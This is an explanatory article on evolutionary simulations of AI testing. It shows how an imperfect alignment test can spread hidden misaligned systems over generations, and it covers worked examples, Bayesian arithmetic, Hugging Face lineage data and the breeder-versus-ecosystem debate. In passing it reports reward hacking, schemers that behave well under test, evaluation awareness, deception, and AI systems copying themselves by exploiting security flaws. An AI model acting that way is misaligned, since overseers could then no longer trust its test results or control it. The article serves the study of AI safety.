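# Evolutionary simulation of how imperfect testing selects among AI systems

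## What an evolutionary simulation of AI testing is

An evolutionary simulation of AI testing is a computer model in which a set of simplified AI systems goes through many rounds of testing, selection and copying. Researchers use such models to study what an imperfect test favours over time if developers repeatedly test AI systems, keep those that pass and build the next ones from them.

Each simulated system is a few numbers rather than a working AI model, and two of these numbers matter most. The *test score* is what the evaluator measures and selects on. The *true value* is how good the system's effects really are, which the evaluator cannot see. Repeated testing would produce better systems if the two always agreed, but they do not, and there are two plausible guesses about what happens as a result. One is that even a mediocre test rejects more bad systems than good ones, so enough rounds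 leave mostly good ones. The other is that each round also multiplies the bad systems that pass, until only bad systems remain. A simulation lets a researcher find the conditions under which each guess is right.

### Why a test measures a stand-in

An alignment evaluation is a test of whether an AI system behaves as the people responsible for it intend. The evaluator gives the system questions or tasks, and a human judge or a second AI model scores the responses. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes automated scoring as the current standard and states that benchmark results dominate decisions about which models to release.

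Developers ultimately care about a system's effects after release, including in situations the tests didn't cover. No test can measure those effects in advance, so evaluators use behaviour on a sample of tasks as a proxy. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call this kind of evaluation "phenotypic", a term from biology for judging an organism by its outward traits, and point out that it has limited ability to detect rare catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails once in a million conversations will almost certainly pass a test of a thousand conversations.

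A test can also reward the wrong thing. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a coding agent whose training reward is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a second model. If some test cases contain errors, an agent that aims only at correct code earns less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty cases. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (2023), gives an example from outside computing. The US government required cars to pass an emissions test, and Volkswagen installed software that changed how the engine ran during the test. Hendrycks writes that the government thought it was rewarding low emissions when it was actually rewarding cars for passing the test.

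Simulations reduce all of this to one number, the *score-value correlation* (ρ), which measures how closely the test score tracks the true value, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

### Hidden misalignment, with and without a plan

In these models, a system is misaligned if its true value is negative, and the misalignment is hidden if the system still passes the test. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, very similar or even identical behaviour in training can be followed by radically different outcomes after release, depending on what motivated the behaviour.

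Some hidden misalignment would involve a plan. AI safety researchers call a system a "schemer" if it has a goal of its own and behaves well under testing because passing will give it influence later. Such a plan is much easier to carry out if the system can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

But a system can also have a harmful trait that the test happens to miss. *The behavioral selection model* mentions a model studied by Anthropic researchers that exploited flaws in its scoring on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. An evaluator who looked only at chat would have passed it without the model having to hide anything.

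Animals show the same range. Hendrycks, in lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, distinguishes three kinds of deception: ingrained deception, such as camouflage; deception that an animal learns by trial and error; and deception that requires a model of another mind, as when a chimpanzee misleads others about where food is. Camouflage needs no intention. In the online experiment of *Shining a light on camouflage evolution*, human players acted as the predator in 20 generations of selection by hunting computer-drawn prey as fast as they could. The prey consisted of an image and the "genes" that generated it, so it could not plan to hide.

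The simulations of AI testing model deception as a kind of camouflage, which requires no intent to deceive. A *hidden misaligned variant* is a simulated system that passes the test although its true value is negative. Eicher builds each system from units called beliefs and defines a *deceptive belief* as one with a positive test score and a negative true value, so this term implies no intent either. A scheming system could change its behaviour as soon as developers changed the test, whereas a simulated variant responds to the new test with the traits it already has. Researchers can therefore use the models to study whether hidden misalignment spreads without any cunning, but can learn little from them about how a cunning system would respond to a countermeasure.

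### One generation with five systems

The *population* is the set of simulated systems that exist at one time, and a *generation* is one round of testing, selection and copying. For example, a population could contain five systems, each of which passes the test if it scores above zero.

| System | Test score | True value | Copies in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.4 | 2 |
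| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| E | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

Systems A and C are good and pass, while D is good but fails. E is bad and fails, and B, the hidden misaligned variant, passes. The test is still useful, with a correlation of about 0.41 between score and value across the five systems. Its *false pass rate*, the probability that a misaligned system passes, is one half because B passes and E fails.

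*Selection* is the step in which test scores determine which systems leave offspring. Suppose the two highest scorers leave two copies each, the third leaves one and the rest leave none. A system's *fitness* is the number of offspring it leaves relative to the others, so A and B are the fittest here, and D and E have a fitness of zero. *Inheritance* is the passing of a system's traits to its offspring. The copies in this example are exact, so a copy of B has B's test score and B's true value. The evaluator then applies the same rule again.

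| Generation | Population | Average test score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D, E | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 1 | A, A, B, B, C | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 2 | A, B, B, B, B | 0.88 | −0.20 |
| 3 | B, B, B, B, B | 0.90 | −0.40 |

After one generation the average true value has more than quadrupled, because the test has removed E, the worst system. A developer who could measure true value at that point would conclude that the testing works. But the same round also doubled B's share of the population, from a fifth to two fifths. With the openly bad system gone, B's only serious competitor is A, which scores 0.1 lower. By the third generation every member of the population carries the same variant, a state called *fixation*, and the average test score is the highest so far.

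The result depends heavily on that 0.1. If A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8, with everything else unchanged, A reaches fixation in three generations and the average true value ends at 0.60. The correlation barely differs between the two cases (0.47 against 0.41). It describes the whole population, while selection increasingly acts on the few systems at the top. A test that separates good systems from terrible ones quite well may still rank the best two in the wrong order.

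*Selection strength*, written β, is how steeply a system's chance of leaving copies rises with its test score. Under weaker selection, the top scorer might leave two copies, the bottom scorer none, and every other system one. Starting from the original table, B still reaches fixation, but in four generations instead of three.

Most simulations also include chance. In the Moran process, a standard model described in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, one randomly chosen individual dies at each step and a newborn replaces it. Fitter individuals are more likely to be the parent, so a fitter variant usually spreads, though a run of bad luck can eliminate it. *Drift* is change in a population's make-up caused by chance in which systems leave copies. It matters most when populations are small or scores are close, so in a population of five, A could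 easily beat B by luck.

*Mutation* is a change in an inherited trait between parent and offspring. Suppose one of the two copies of A in generation 1 mutates, so that its test score rises from 0.8 to 0.95 while its true value stays at 0.6. Under the original rule, the mutant displaces B and reaches fixation in generation 4. The same improvement in a copy of B would have spread at least as easily. The rule rewards a higher test score by the same amount whether or not the true value also rises.

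### Where the method comes from

The idea that machines might evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace it to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who speculated in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) dates the first rigorous theory of self-reproducing machines, and the first working examples in software and hardware, to the 1940s and 1950s. Engineers later used selection as a design tool. In a genetic algorithm, a program scores a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with small changes, and repeats. Genetic algorithms belong to a family of methods called evolutionary computation. Biologists have used related techniques to study evolution in digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate.

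Hendrycks's 2023 paper applied this tradition to AI safety. It starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified as sufficient for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three. There will be many AI agents with different goals and abilities. Developers build new systems by modifying or imitating old ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures and datasets that worked before. Companies will adopt and copy some systems more than others.

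The paper's second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system has selfish intent. Hendrycks compares two agents, one with the rule never to break the law and the other with the rule not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and more, so on average it will perform better, and competing firms will choose it. Altruism does evolve in nature, through reciprocity and kinship, but Hendrycks expects neither to protect humans, who will have little to offer advanced AI systems in return and are not their relatives.

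In one passage, Hendrycks applies the reasoning to testing, writing that few AI systems in a large population may at first be able to conceal undesirable behaviour. Humans are less likely to shut those few down because they do not look dangerous, so this ability becomes more common. Later simulations quantify this claim.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they place AI near the less Darwinian end because ideas pass freely between competing lineages, designs change in large leaps and, most importantly, engineers direct the process with foresight. They think domestication, in which breeders may select for docility and obedience, is a better comparison. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and maintains that selection for usefulness makes AI the opposite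 of selfish. Boudry and Friederich grant, however, that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would pose a grave danger.

The domestication argument is a good reply to the claim that selection itself breeds selfishness, but a weaker reply to the claim about testing. A dog breeder can see which puppies bite, whereas an AI evaluator sees test scores and can select only for the appearance of docility. In the five-system example, B takes over even though humans control every act of copying. Müller and colleagues argue similarly in their reply to Boudry that even human-controlled "breeding" can go wrong. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their earlier work, compares imperfect control over AI reproduction to antibiotics, because such control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it.

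Formal models of the problem followed. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, treated training on human feedback as a game in which better-performing strategies spread. In this kind of training, people's judgments of a model's answers steer its further training. It led to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions but rewarded misalignment when the human judge's choices were biased. *Evolving Deception* (2026) used real language models as competing bidders and found that agents optimised solely for winning converged on highly deceptive strategies. In April 2026, Eicher published a simulation of populations under repeated alignment testing, and Harris published *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, which covers the case in which AI systems design their own successors.

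### What a simulation adds to a verbal argument

Much of the debate still relies on verbal arguments. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that evaluation favours variants that are good at appearing safe without being safe, so the gap between behaviour under evaluation and behaviour in use widens over the generations. This argument is incomplete, because evaluation also retains variants that appear safe and are safe. The gap widens only if the unsafe variants have some further advantage, for example because they score slightly higher, as B does, or because mutation produces them more often.

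To write a simulation, a researcher has to specify how test scores relate to true values at the start, what offspring inherit, how often traits mutate and how strongly selection favors higher scores. The researcher can then change one of these settings, keep the others fixed and see whether the conclusion still holds.

Evolutionary biologists have long used models in this way. In *Not Just a Theory*, Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014) call them proof-of-concept models and argue that they test verbal reasoning. In one of their examples, biologists had assumed for years that indiscriminate altruism would evolve if animals stayed close to where they were born, since the neighbours who benefit are mostly relatives. A simple model by Taylor showed that this does not follow, because relatives who live close together also compete with one another. The verbal argument had left out this competition,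 which exactly cancels the benefit of altruism in the model.

Servedio and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of assumption. Some only keep the mathematics manageable, as a constant population size usually would in a simulation of AI testing. Others, such as the mutation rate, are worth varying to see their effect. A few are critical because the model does not test the hypothesis without them. Here the critical assumptions are that new AI systems inherit traits from the ones that passed, and that the test score can differ from the true value. A simulation assumes both, so only evidence about how developers build and test AI systems can show whether they are true.

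## Deciding which real process the simulation stands for

How much new AI systems inherit from the ones that passed depends on which real process the simulation represents. Developers choose between AI systems in several ways, and a "generation" means something different in each. It could be one step of a training run, which takes seconds, or a commercial release that took a year. Even with the same test and the same ideas for building systems, one process might leave half of the passing models aligned and another only a tenth.

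### Four candidate processes

The table compares four processes that a simulated population could stand for. The scales are rough.

| Process | What a new system inherits | What varies | Who or what selects | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in one training run | Almost everything from the previous step | Nothing, since only one version exists at a time | A formula that calculates each change from the training score | One system, thousands to millions of steps |
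| Discarding and retraining whole models | Nothing from the rejected model | The training method, the data and the random starting point | The developer, using a test at the end | A few large models, with no line of descent |
| Successive releases and models fine-tuned from them | Weights, or data and design | Further training, chosen by each developer | Companies, then users and other developers | Millions of public models, mostly a few generations deep |
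| Automated search over AI agents | The parent's program code | Changes to the code, written by a language model | A program that applies benchmarks set by people | Dozens to thousands of agents |

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training by gradient descent, a program measures the model's errors on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect those errors, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce them. The program keeps only one version of the model, so even if a modeller counts each shift as a generation, there is no population to select from. The program also doesn't rely on chance mutations, because it calculates which small changes to the weights would reduce the errors. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures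 and training procedures, and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

Retraining is closer to selection in the ordinary sense. The developer trains a complete model, tests it and, if it fails, discards it and starts again with another method. The test accepts or rejects finished models but doesn't change them. However, the next model inherits nothing from a rejected one, and large models cost so much to train that developers can make only a few attempts.

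Releases form lines of descent. A company usually builds a new model with data, code and methods from the last one. If the company publishes the weights, other developers can continue the line by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces such families on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the IBM model, and only two of those had descendants.

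The fourth candidate involves AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system for improving coding agents automatically, keeps an archive of agents, picks one as a parent and has a language model write a modified version. It then scores the new agent on programming tasks. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that success on these tasks largely determines which agents become parents.

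Agent search has the mechanics of an evolutionary simulation, with an explicit population, heritable code and a numerical score, but the score measures programming skill rather than alignment. Successive model releases fit the question better, since the worry is about developers who repeatedly test models and build on the ones that pass. They are also the hardest to describe with a single selection rule, because a company, its customers and thousands of outside developers all influence which models later ones are built on.

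### Selecting with a test and training on it

In 2025, AI safety researchers debated a thought experiment about the difference between retraining and gradient descent. In it, a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. For any misaligned model that fails, a small change to the weights would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

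Suppose the developer saves the test until the end of training. They pick an idea at random, train a model and test it. If the model fails, they discard it and try another idea. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Because 18% of models pass, the developer needs five or six training runs on average to get a model that passes.

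The alternative is to add the test to the training score, so that failing it counts as an error. Gradient descent then pushes every model towards passing. The smallest change that makes a misaligned model pass leaves it misaligned. Almost all models would probably pass, and only 10% of them would be aligned, the same share as with no test.

The first figure follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The second is a judgement about how gradient descent would behave, which experiments on training against detectors can test. An analogy from the same debate makes the judgement plausible. Someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker could ask strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed would probably speak French. But if the donor announced the sentence on a poster in advance, people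 who spoke no French would look up the answer.

Discarding failures helps much less when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of the ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing the test raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, which is a probability of about 2%.

Real development falls somewhere between the two policies. Developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next and push the score as high as they can, rather than drawing training ideas at random until one reaches a pass mark. This allows some adaptation to the test, although it is a far less efficient way to search for ways of passing than gradient descent.

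### Objections to the arithmetic

A published reply disputes the conclusion that developers should never train on an alignment test. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

In the thought experiment, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio in brackets is 9, so the odds after passing are even. Training on the test reduces the ratio to 1, because everything passes. But it could also change the odds before the test, which the original argument holds fixed. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would have a 60% chance of alignment even though the test had become useless, which is better than the 50% chance when the test works.

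This could happen if the test is applied early in training, when a weak model may be unable to fake a good result and the easiest way to pass may be to acquire the values the test checks for. If those values persist as the model becomes more capable, the early training will have helped, even though the finished model could fake a good result. But a test that rewards a model for confessing few mistakes could favour a model that never admits any over an honest one with small flaws. Misaligned models would then pass more often than aligned ones, and discarding the models that failed would increase the share that are misaligned.

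The choice of policy also depends on how many training runs a developer can afford. In the reply's example, each run costs $10 billion, and an organisation might agree to discard several before giving up on the approach. A developer who can afford only one run cannot use a policy that needs five or six, and would do better to improve the odds that the first model is aligned. Neither side of the debate has measured how much training on a test raises the share of aligned models or how much less reliable it makes the test, so arithmetic alone cannot settle which policy is better.

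A separate objection is that training ideas succeed or fail together. In the thought experiment, each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. In practice, the same community devises most ideas and applies them to similar models and data. Alignment may turn out to be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually get one whether or not any of the ideas work. That model has only a 10% chance of being aligned, which is no better than the estimate for training on the test. Each failure is evidence that the ideas are bad, and a model that passes after a single failure already has only a 10% chance of being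 aligned.

The truth is probably less extreme, since some ideas could fail even if alignment were easy. Still, the objection undermines the policy of simply trying again. The reply recommends using failed runs to learn which ideas to abandon. The objection also means that a simulation should not draw its starting systems independently by default. If all the systems come from similar methods, their true values should also be similar, and selection will have less variation to act on.

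### Replacing rejected models with descendants

In most evolutionary simulations, the developer replaces the systems that failed with copies of those that passed, rather than starting afresh or adjusting a single model. The same 10% starting share and 90% accurate test can then lead to very different outcomes, depending on why some misaligned systems passed.

Misaligned systems might have passed by luck, for example because the evaluator drew easy questions. If each round uses a new random draw, a copy of a lucky system has only a 10% chance of passing again, while a copy of an aligned system has a 90% chance. The errors are independent, so each round multiplies by nine the odds that a surviving system is aligned.

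Misaligned systems might instead have passed because of a trait that the test cannot detect. Their copies inherit this trait, so they pass every time. The first round removes the misaligned systems that the test can catch, and later rounds remove no more.

Mutation can make the second case worse. Suppose that in each generation 5% of the offspring of aligned systems become misaligned in a way the test misses, while 1% of the offspring of hidden misaligned systems become aligned. There may be more ways for a trait to go wrong than to go right, which would explain the difference in rates. The table shows the share of aligned systems among those that pass.

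| Where the systems in each round come from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs, unrelated to earlier ones | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copies of systems that passed; test errors are random | 50% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Copies of systems that passed; test errors are inherited | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same, with mutation | 50% | 48% | 46% | 36% |

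With mutation, the share of aligned systems keeps falling towards 17%, where mutations into and out of alignment balance. Every system in that population passes the test. The mutation rates are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on their exact values. As long as aligned and misaligned systems pass equally often, the test can't counteract the effect of mutation.

These calculations assume a large population and a simple pass mark. In a population of a few models, chance differences in which ones get copied could outweigh the trends in the table. With a graded score, a misaligned system that a strict pass mark would have eliminated may leave a few offspring, one of which may score better. Graded selection can therefore reach some of the hidden misaligned variants that gradient descent would find, but more slowly and by trial and error.

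### Inheritance among public models

Hugging Face provides unusually rich data on whether real models resemble their parents. Laufer and colleagues collected records of 1.86 million models from the site. Each record lists features such as the model's licence, languages and task, and often names the parent model it was derived from. The researchers treated this text as the model's DNA. Two-thirds of the models also had a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model and its uses.

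To measure family resemblance, they listed the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight and calculated how closely two lists matched. They compared pairs of models with different relationships, such as parent and child or two models with the same parent. For this analysis they used only fine-tuned models with a single parent, which corresponds to asexual reproduction. Related models were much more alike than random pairs. The overall pattern was the same when they compared the text character by character or used the model cards instead.

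On Hugging Face, sibling models were more alike than parents and children. This does not fit a simple model of inheritance in which each child copies its parent with a few random changes. Siblings would then differ more from each other than from their parent, because both sets of changes would separate them. Laufer and colleagues infer that mutation is fast and directed, so that children of the same parent tend to change in the same ways.

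They measured mutation as the share of a trait that differs between parent and child. For a trait with only one value, such as the licence, this is the share of parent-child pairs in which the value changed. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 pairs and the listed task in 23%. The changes had clear directions:

- Licences moved from restrictive and commercial terms towards permissive ones and "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to stay open, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence.
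- Models that supported many languages had children that listed fewer, most often English.
- Model cards shrank to about half the length of the parent's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards that described themselves as automatically generated.

Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", but they are not drift in the biological sense of change through chance.

Boudry and Friederich ask whether mutations in AI will come from copying errors, as in DNA, or from deliberate changes by designers. On Hugging Face, developers make the changes on purpose, and many of them make similar changes. A simulation in which traits mutate at random and equally in both directions would leave this out. It would be more realistic to give mutation a direction and see how the outcome depends on that direction.

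Boudry and Friederich point out that AI lineages become tangled as innovations spread between them. Developers can merge two or more models into one, which gives the offspring several parents, but merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivation in Laufer and colleagues' records. This supports using simple family trees for weights. However, training data and techniques also pass between unrelated models, and the records do not capture that.

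The study does not measure models' behaviour or hidden values. A licence is a label that a developer chooses, and two models with identical labels could behave quite differently. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that fills in the same fields automatically. The study provides evidence of inheritance and variation but little about selection, because it does not show that any particular trait causes a model to leave more descendants. Some lineages reach nearly 40 generations, but few are long, and many families consist mostly of direct children of one popular model.

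*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring inheritance in the models themselves. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the researchers found that the model's descendants inherit this increase. They built 25 small family trees of models and tried to reconstruct them from these probabilities alone. Given the original training examples, their method found the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with 17% or less for random guessing. They also cite earlier work in which inputs designed to make a model misbehave worked better on a fine-tuned model if they were developed on its base model rather than on an unrelated one.

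A weakness can therefore pass from parent to child without appearing on any label, much as hidden misalignment does in the simulations. But a vulnerability to certain inputs differs from a harmful value, and the two may not be equally heritable. The larger study is also limited because, as Ogawa and colleagues point out, reporting a model's parent on sites such as Hugging Face is optional and nobody verifies the reports.

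### Breeders and ecosystems

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to Darwinian evolution. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without such control. An early example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception emerged there although nobody had selected for them.

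A simulation of imperfect testing represents a breeder scenario, because the evaluator's test score determines how many copies each system leaves. In an ecosystem scenario, fitness would depend on how well a system obtained computing power and avoided deletion. The test would matter only if someone shut systems down for failing it. Results from one kind of simulation do not carry over to the other without further argument.

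Boudry replied to the PNAS paper in Quillette in May 2026 (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*) and then in a letter to PNAS in July (*Domesticated, not feral*). He thinks AI is much further from uncontrolled evolution than Müller and colleagues suggest. They presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that the machine is still a form of breeding, because people chose the programming tasks on which it selects agents.

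The two sides also disagree about how much control breeders have when there are many of them. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can copy and modify an open model and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, which resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. The Hugging Face data weaken this second point, because many independent developers did push models in the same directions, at least on licences, languages and documentation. Models can therefore converge even with many people selecting them, if those people face similar pressures.

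Another disagreement is about the traits under selection. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk that made no difference to human control, whereas developers will select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may weaken it. Boudry points to chess programs, which now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. But Boudry and Friederich themselves note that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and they report a widespread expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that have one. The example shows that skill at one task can grow without any loss of control, but it is weaker evidence about systems that understand how their developers evaluate them.

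Deception is the part of the dispute closest to the simulations. Müller and colleagues say that AI models already show deceptive abilities, and that these make it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks most of this behaviour is imitation of human text. He argues that a Darwinian explanation would require deceptiveness to be heritable and deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He thinks the opposite is happening, because AI companies retrain models that deceive, and he cites an analysis by Will Rinehart in which newer models score better on alignment tests.

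Boudry's conditions are sound, and a simulation has to specify each of them. His evidence that selection works against deception is less convincing. Companies can retrain a model in response to deception only if they detect it, and both sides should expect scores on alignment tests to rise. In the five-system example, the average test score rose in every generation while the average true value fell below zero. Boudry and Friederich also argue that a Darwinian story requires each generation to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing. That is true of a trait that builds up gradually, but a hidden misaligned variant that exists from the start, like system B, only needs to be copied more often than its competitors.

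Müller and colleagues argue that evaluators can judge only outward behaviour, but this does not worry Boudry much. In *What Does AI Want?*, he accepts that developers may not understand how their systems work inside, but points out that animal breeders domesticated dogs without knowing anything about genetics. Those breeders, however, could see the behaviour that mattered. Boudry and Friederich also caution that "domesticated" means only that humans control reproduction, not that the result is safe. A military, for example, could deliberately breed lethal systems.

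In their reply to the letter, Müller and colleagues rely mainly on evidence that human control of AI reproduction could fail. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to do so. They accept that these abilities did not result from evolution, but argue that such abilities could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. They want regulation before that happens. Boudry objects that their precautionary reasoning ignores the benefits that would be lost, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

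Rana and Singh (2026) argue in another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems would be easier to apply if someone could measure where a given system falls. They propose that regulators assess an AI deployment's capacity to evolve, examining both the model and the whole system around it. The same model could be under a breeder's control on a company's servers but outside it once it runs in an agent that can copy its own files.

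## Representing hidden values and an imperfect test

After choosing which real process to simulate, a modeller has to decide what numbers represent each system. This choice can determine the outcome in advance. In one common representation, stricter selection always produces better systems as long as the test beats chance, but with a slightly different kind of test error, the strictest selection produces no improvement.

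### Types with fixed pass rates

The simplest representation sorts systems into a few types, such as aligned and misaligned, and gives each type a fixed probability of passing the test. The thought experiment about retraining worked this way. A modeller can add a third type, misaligned systems that always pass, to represent a flaw the test cannot detect.

Types suit a test with a pass mark, and anyone can check the results by hand. But all systems of one type are interchangeable, so a slightly harmful system counts the same as a catastrophic one, and a system can improve its chances of passing only by changing type. The pass rates also hold only for systems from a particular source. In *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, the essay that proposed the thought experiment, they apply to models trained with ideas from the developer's existing list. A developer who adopts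 new training methods would need new pass rates.

### A test score and a true value

Giving each system two numbers, as in the five-system example, allows for differences of degree. Selection can favour a score of 0.9 over 0.8, and the modeller can track how harmful the systems are as well as how many are harmful. But the modeller also has to specify how scores and values are related across the population.

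The usual choice is a correlated normal distribution, in which each number follows a bell curve and ρ sets how closely the two move together. Eicher generates each pair from two independent random draws, Z₁ and Z₂, which both come from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

v = μᵥ + σᵥZ₁

a = μₐ + σₐ(ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²) Z₂)

Here v is the true value and a is the test score. The μs are their averages and the σs are their standard deviations, which measure spread. The random draw Z₁ determines the true value, and the test score combines Z₁ with an unrelated draw, Z₂. At ρ = 1, Z₂ drops out and the value can be calculated exactly from the score. At ρ = 0, the score depends on Z₂ alone and carries no information about the value.

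### Many beliefs and many questions

Eicher applies these equations to beliefs rather than to whole systems. A belief in this model is any piece of information that influences behaviour, and a system is a set of beliefs, each with its own a and v. The system's overall score therefore depends on which questions the evaluator asks.

The activation A(b, q) is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly belief b influences the answer to question q. In Eicher's simpler versions, each question fully activates a small random subset of beliefs and ignores the rest. In a more elaborate version, every belief and every question has a random list of 16 numbers, and a question activates a belief more strongly if their lists are similar. The scoring then has three parts:

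- The score on one question is the average test score of the system's beliefs, weighted by activation: F_q = Σ A(b, q) a(b) ÷ Σ A(b, q).
- The overall test score, F, is the average of F_q over all questions that activate at least one of the system's beliefs.
- The true value, U, is the sum of v(b) over all the system's beliefs, including any that no question activates.

For example, a system could have three beliefs:

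| Belief | Test score (a) | True value (v) | Questions that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Question 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.9 | Questions 1 and 2 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.7 | None |

The system scores 0.7 on question 1 and 0.6 on question 2, so its overall score is 0.65, but its true value is −1.1. If the evaluator adds a question that activates belief 3, the overall score drops to 0.17. However, no extra question can expose belief 2, because its test score is positive and is the same for every question that activates it.

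Eicher measures two properties of the test as a whole. *Coverage* is the share of all possible beliefs that at least one question activates. *Question correlation* measures how much two questions overlap by comparing which beliefs they activate and how strongly. If the correlation is high, the second question adds little information.

Low coverage makes the test less accurate for whole systems than for single beliefs. If the questions activate a random half of each system's beliefs, all to the same degree, the correlation between overall score and true value is ρ/√2, so a ρ of 0.8 for beliefs becomes about 0.57 for systems.

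Unlike a model that represents each system with a single pair of numbers, the belief model can show harmful traits spreading because they occur in the same system as high-scoring ones. But it treats beliefs as independent and adds up their effects, which Eicher lists among its limitations. As a result, two beliefs that are harmless separately can't become dangerous in combination in the model.

### The starting share of deceptive beliefs

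Eicher's *deceptiveness ratio* is the share of a system's beliefs that are deceptive (positive test score, negative true value). In the example above it is one third, because only belief 2 qualifies. If scores and values both average zero, the expected ratio before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

We can derive this by setting both standard deviations to 1 and plotting each belief as a point, with Z₁ on the horizontal axis and Z₂ on the vertical axis. The two draws are independent and equally spread, so the points form a circular cloud. A wedge with its tip at the centre therefore contains a share of the points equal to its angle divided by 360°.

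Beliefs with a negative true value fill the left half of the diagram. Beliefs with a positive test score fill the half on one side of a line through the centre. This line is horizontal at ρ = 0 and tilts towards the vertical as ρ rises. The deceptive beliefs lie where the two halves overlap, in a wedge with an angle of arccos(ρ). Dividing this angle by that of a full circle gives the formula.

| ρ | Angle of the wedge | Share of deceptive beliefs | Share of harmful beliefs that score above zero |
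|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.167 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.102 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.051 | 10% |

The last column is the false pass rate for beliefs. It is twice the share of deceptive beliefs, because half of all beliefs are harmful. Even at a correlation of 0.8, a fifth of the harmful beliefs pass the test. Catching 90% of them requires a correlation of about 0.95.

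Eicher uses the formula to check that the program draws beliefs correctly before evolution starts. The formula does not describe later generations, and it counts a belief with a true value of −0.01 the same as one with a true value of −3. It also fails if the averages are not zero. For example, if the test scored most beliefs above zero, more beliefs would be deceptive at the same ρ.

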